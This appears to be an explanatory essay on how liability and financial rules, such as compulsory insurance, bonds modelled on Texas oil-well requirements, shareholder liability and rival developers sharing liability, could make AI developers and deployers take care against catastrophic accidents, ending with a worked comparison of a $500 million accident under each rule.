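Shavell finds that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-asset rule if insurers can observe care and legislators set both requirements at the best level. If insurers can't observe care, either rule could be better. For example, suppose someone with 50 in assets could spend 2.49 to cut the chance of causing 100 in harm from 15% to 10%. They would do so because it saves them 2.50 in expected damages. If they first had to spend some of their assets on an insurance premium, they would have less to lose and would stop taking care.

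These results concern care that makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study care that makes accidents less severe, and find that it can be best to ban people from an activity if they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause.

### Can insurers check AI developers?

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, studies when insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Insurers can inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. They can also pay for safety research. For example, American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

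Insurers don't always do this. Some have charged too little in order to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper or hide information to avoid liability. Trout thinks insurers can improve safety most where a rare catastrophe would harm strangers, because the company's own customers then put less pressure on it to be careful.

An AI insurer would have one advantage over a truck insurer. If it covered 1,000 deployers that used the same model, it could inspect the model once and use the results to price every policy. But a flaw in the model could also cause many accidents at once. If 20 deployers each caused $500 million of harm in the same year, the insurer would owe almost $10 billion. An insurer that could not pay those claims would itself be judgment-proof, and might have little reason to spend money on preventing the accidents.

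It is also hard to set a premium for an accident that has never happened. Insurance policies typically exclude the kinds of catastrophe Trout has in mind, and in October 2025 Friedman still described commercial insurance for AI catastrophes as a future possibility.

Trout does not expect the market to solve this by itself and suggests requiring the leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophic risks. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialist insurer that covers them all, as shipowners do with protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Each would then have a reason to care about the others' safety, since one developer's catastrophe could raise everyone's premiums.

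The insurance requirement would exclude routine risks. It would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer could otherwise meet the requirement by moving its own money into a subsidiary. Trout prefers this narrow requirement to a broad one with low limits, which would do little about catastrophes.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that financial requirements can improve safety comes from oil and gas companies in Texas. They have to seal, or "plug", their wells when production ends to keep methane and polluted water from escaping. A company that goes bankrupt first may leave that job to the state.

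In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to have a bond. The requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The firms that sold these bonds based their prices partly on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

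Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the results. Many small companies left the industry, while large ones were hardly affected:

| Size of company | Left in the year before the rule took effect | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
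| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Boomhower's online appendix shows that the smallest 80% of the remaining companies cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and it may have cost society more than it was worth.

The number of unplugged wells left to the state by companies that went out of business fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Small drillers' violations fell noticeably, while large drillers' barely changed, as the theory predicts. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

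The blowout figure is less certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so we can't tell from it whether the small drillers were responsible for the fall. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a 51% drop, with a wide margin of error.

Some of the improvement came from dangerous companies leaving rather than from companies becoming more careful. Both changes made Texas safer, but a similar rule for AI deployers might also work partly by forcing small companies to close.

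The required bonds could be small. Under the *Blanket Bond* (2026) section of the current Texas Natural Resources Code, a company with ten or fewer wells needs a $25,000 bond. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so plugging ten would cost at least $200,000. But the smallest fifth of producers earned less than about $27,000 a year before the rule, so even a small bond could matter to them. They also had to find a guarantor or put up the cash themselves.

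### How bonds fail

Legislators often set bonds too low, as they did for West Virginia's coal mines. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that oil and gas bonds in 11 of 13 states could not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

Bonds can also be hard to get. M&K Oil, a family company in Wyoming, tried several times to buy one but could not find a seller, and its chief executive did not know why, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025). The company had to deposit the full amount in cash, which left it with less money for daily operations. Like a minimum-asset rule, a cash bond can push a small company out of the market even if it works carefully.

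Bonds also have not stopped companies from passing on their clean-up costs by selling wells to financially weaker companies. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman, covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. It found that non-producing wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely than other non-producing wells to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales make economic sense, because small companies with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer.

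Cash bonds suit wells better than AI models because every well will eventually need plugging, at a fairly predictable cost, while the deployer's $500 million accident will probably never happen. If money locked up in a bond earned five percentage points less than elsewhere, a $500 million bond would cost $25 million a year to guard against expected harm of $5 million. A guarantee from another company would be cheaper, but the guarantor would find the risk as hard to judge as an insurer would.

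### Making shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for accidents. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company couldn't, in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall, even if the other shareholders couldn't pay their part.

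An investment fund that owned 20% of the $10 million deployer would owe $98 million of the unpaid $490 million. Before investing, it would have a strong reason to ask about monitoring or insist that the deployer buy insurance. If the deployer were a developer's wholly owned subsidiary, the developer would owe the whole $490 million, and victims would not have to pierce the corporate veil.

Collecting the money could be very difficult. A listed company may have many thousands of shareholders in different states and countries. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander stressed the obstacles to suing them across the United States, and Joseph Grundfest stressed the obstacles to suing them abroad. Grundfest also argued that the financial markets would defeat the rule, because shares in dangerous companies might end up with investors whom victims could not reach.

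Shareholders in small companies are easier to find but may not be able to pay. A founder who owned half of the deployer would owe $245 million but might have only $1 million. Under a joint and several rule, the victims could collect what he couldn't pay from the fund. The Cambridge Judge Business School notes that such a rule works better for companies with few shareholders. But a fund might not invest at all if a 20% stake could make it liable for the full $490 million.

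In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki instead proposes making the people who ultimately own and control a company liable for the harm it does. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if the harm appeared later, so a mine's owner could not escape liability by selling the mine before the water became polluted. But the rule depends on actual control, so it might give large investors a reason to stay out of safety decisions, as some parent companies do.

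There is little evidence on how much any of these rules would change companies' behaviour. Nearly every company has limited liability, so researchers have few companies without it to use as a comparison.

### Making rival developers pay

A shareholder rule would still fall short if a leading developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than its owners could pay. Friedman proposed that rival developers cover the rest, an idea he based on the state funds that American insurers pay into when one of them goes bankrupt.

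Suppose a developer does $500 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. Under shared liability, four equally risky rivals would split the remaining $400 billion, owing $100 billion each. That prospect would give them a reason to check the developer's safety work, press it to hire outside auditors and share safety tools with it. Developers know more about AI models than most regulators do, so they might notice problems sooner.

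Sharing the cost doesn't have to make the developer responsible for the harm less careful. If its rivals paid only after the developer had lost everything, it would have as much to lose as it does now. Friedman would consider making rivals pay earlier if the developer's bankruptcy would be dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its technology. The developer could then have to repay its rivals over time.

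The plan could still fail because each rival hopes another will do the checking. Suppose an inspection costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $500 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the four rivals $400 million a year in expected payments, but the one that paid for it would save only $100 million. None would therefore pay for the inspection alone, although all four would gain if they paid $50 million each.

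They would also need access to the developer's models, which the developer might not want competitors to see. Friedman suggests that developers could agree on safety practices and third-party audits, and that the law could exempt these agreements from antitrust rules. But companies could also use such agreements to keep prices high or set standards that new competitors couldn't meet. An agreement to delay a release is especially hard to judge, because it could prevent a disaster or just protect the developers' profits.

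Deciding how much each developer should owe is also hard. Friedman wants riskier developers to pay more, and suggests measuring risk by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. None of these falls when a developer runs better tests, so a formula that used only such measures would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. And a catastrophe might make investors abandon the whole industry, leaving the rivals with much less money just when they had to pay.

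Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on courts first holding the responsible developer liable. If a statute such as Illinois's SB 3444 shielded that developer from liability, there would be no unpaid damages for its rivals to cover.

### The $500 million accident under each rule

In the table, insurers and guarantors charge only enough to cover expected claims. Each saving is calculated as if the other company takes no precaution. The bond is a $50 million guarantee, and the guarantor can take the deployer's $10 million as partial repayment.

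| Rule | Who bears the $500 million | Yearly saving from the deployer's monitoring | Developer's direct saving from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | Deployer $10 million, victims $490 million | $50,000 | None |
| Insurance, and the insurer can see the monitoring | Deployer $10 million, insurer $490 million | $2.5 million | None |
| Insurance, but the insurer can't see it | Deployer $10 million, insurer $490 million | $50,000 at most | None |
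| Minimum assets of $500 million | A richer deployer, since this one can't operate | $2.5 million for the richer deployer | None |
| $50 million bond, priced according to the monitoring | Deployer $10 million, guarantor $40 million, victims $450 million | $250,000 | None |
| Shareholders owe the rest | Deployer $10 million, shareholders up to $490 million | Up to $2.5 million for the deployer and its shareholders together | None, unless it owns shares |
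| Developer owes the rest, and rivals cover what it can't pay | Deployer $10 million, developer $490 million, rivals nothing | $50,000 | $2.45 million |

Friedman's plan adds nothing here, because a developer worth $50 billion can pay $490 million itself. The developer runs the tests because it is liable for what the deployer can't pay, which is the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend.

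Dividing the damages between the two companies would not make both take care in this example. Once one company has halved the risk, the other's precaution cuts it by only another quarter of a percentage point. That cut saves a company at least $1 million in expected damages only if it is responsible for at least $400 million of the harm, and the two companies can't both be responsible for $400 million of a $500 million loss.

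Compulsory insurance could lead to both precautions if the insurer could also check the developer's tests. With monitoring in place, the tests would save the deployer another $1.25 million a year, nearly all of it through a lower premium. The developer could therefore charge up to $1.25 million more for a tested model, which would cover the cost of the tests.

Residual liability could also lead to both testing and monitoring if the developer could see whether the deployer monitored the product. After the developer had run its own tests, monitoring would save it another $1.225 million a year. It could afford to cut its price by $1 million in return for the monitoring, or it could refuse to supply a deployer that didn't monitor.

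The better choice therefore depends partly on whether an insurer can judge the developer's tests more easily than the developer can judge the deployer's monitoring. Compulsory insurance for deployers may be more useful once people have downloaded the model, because it is then much harder for the developer to see how they use it.
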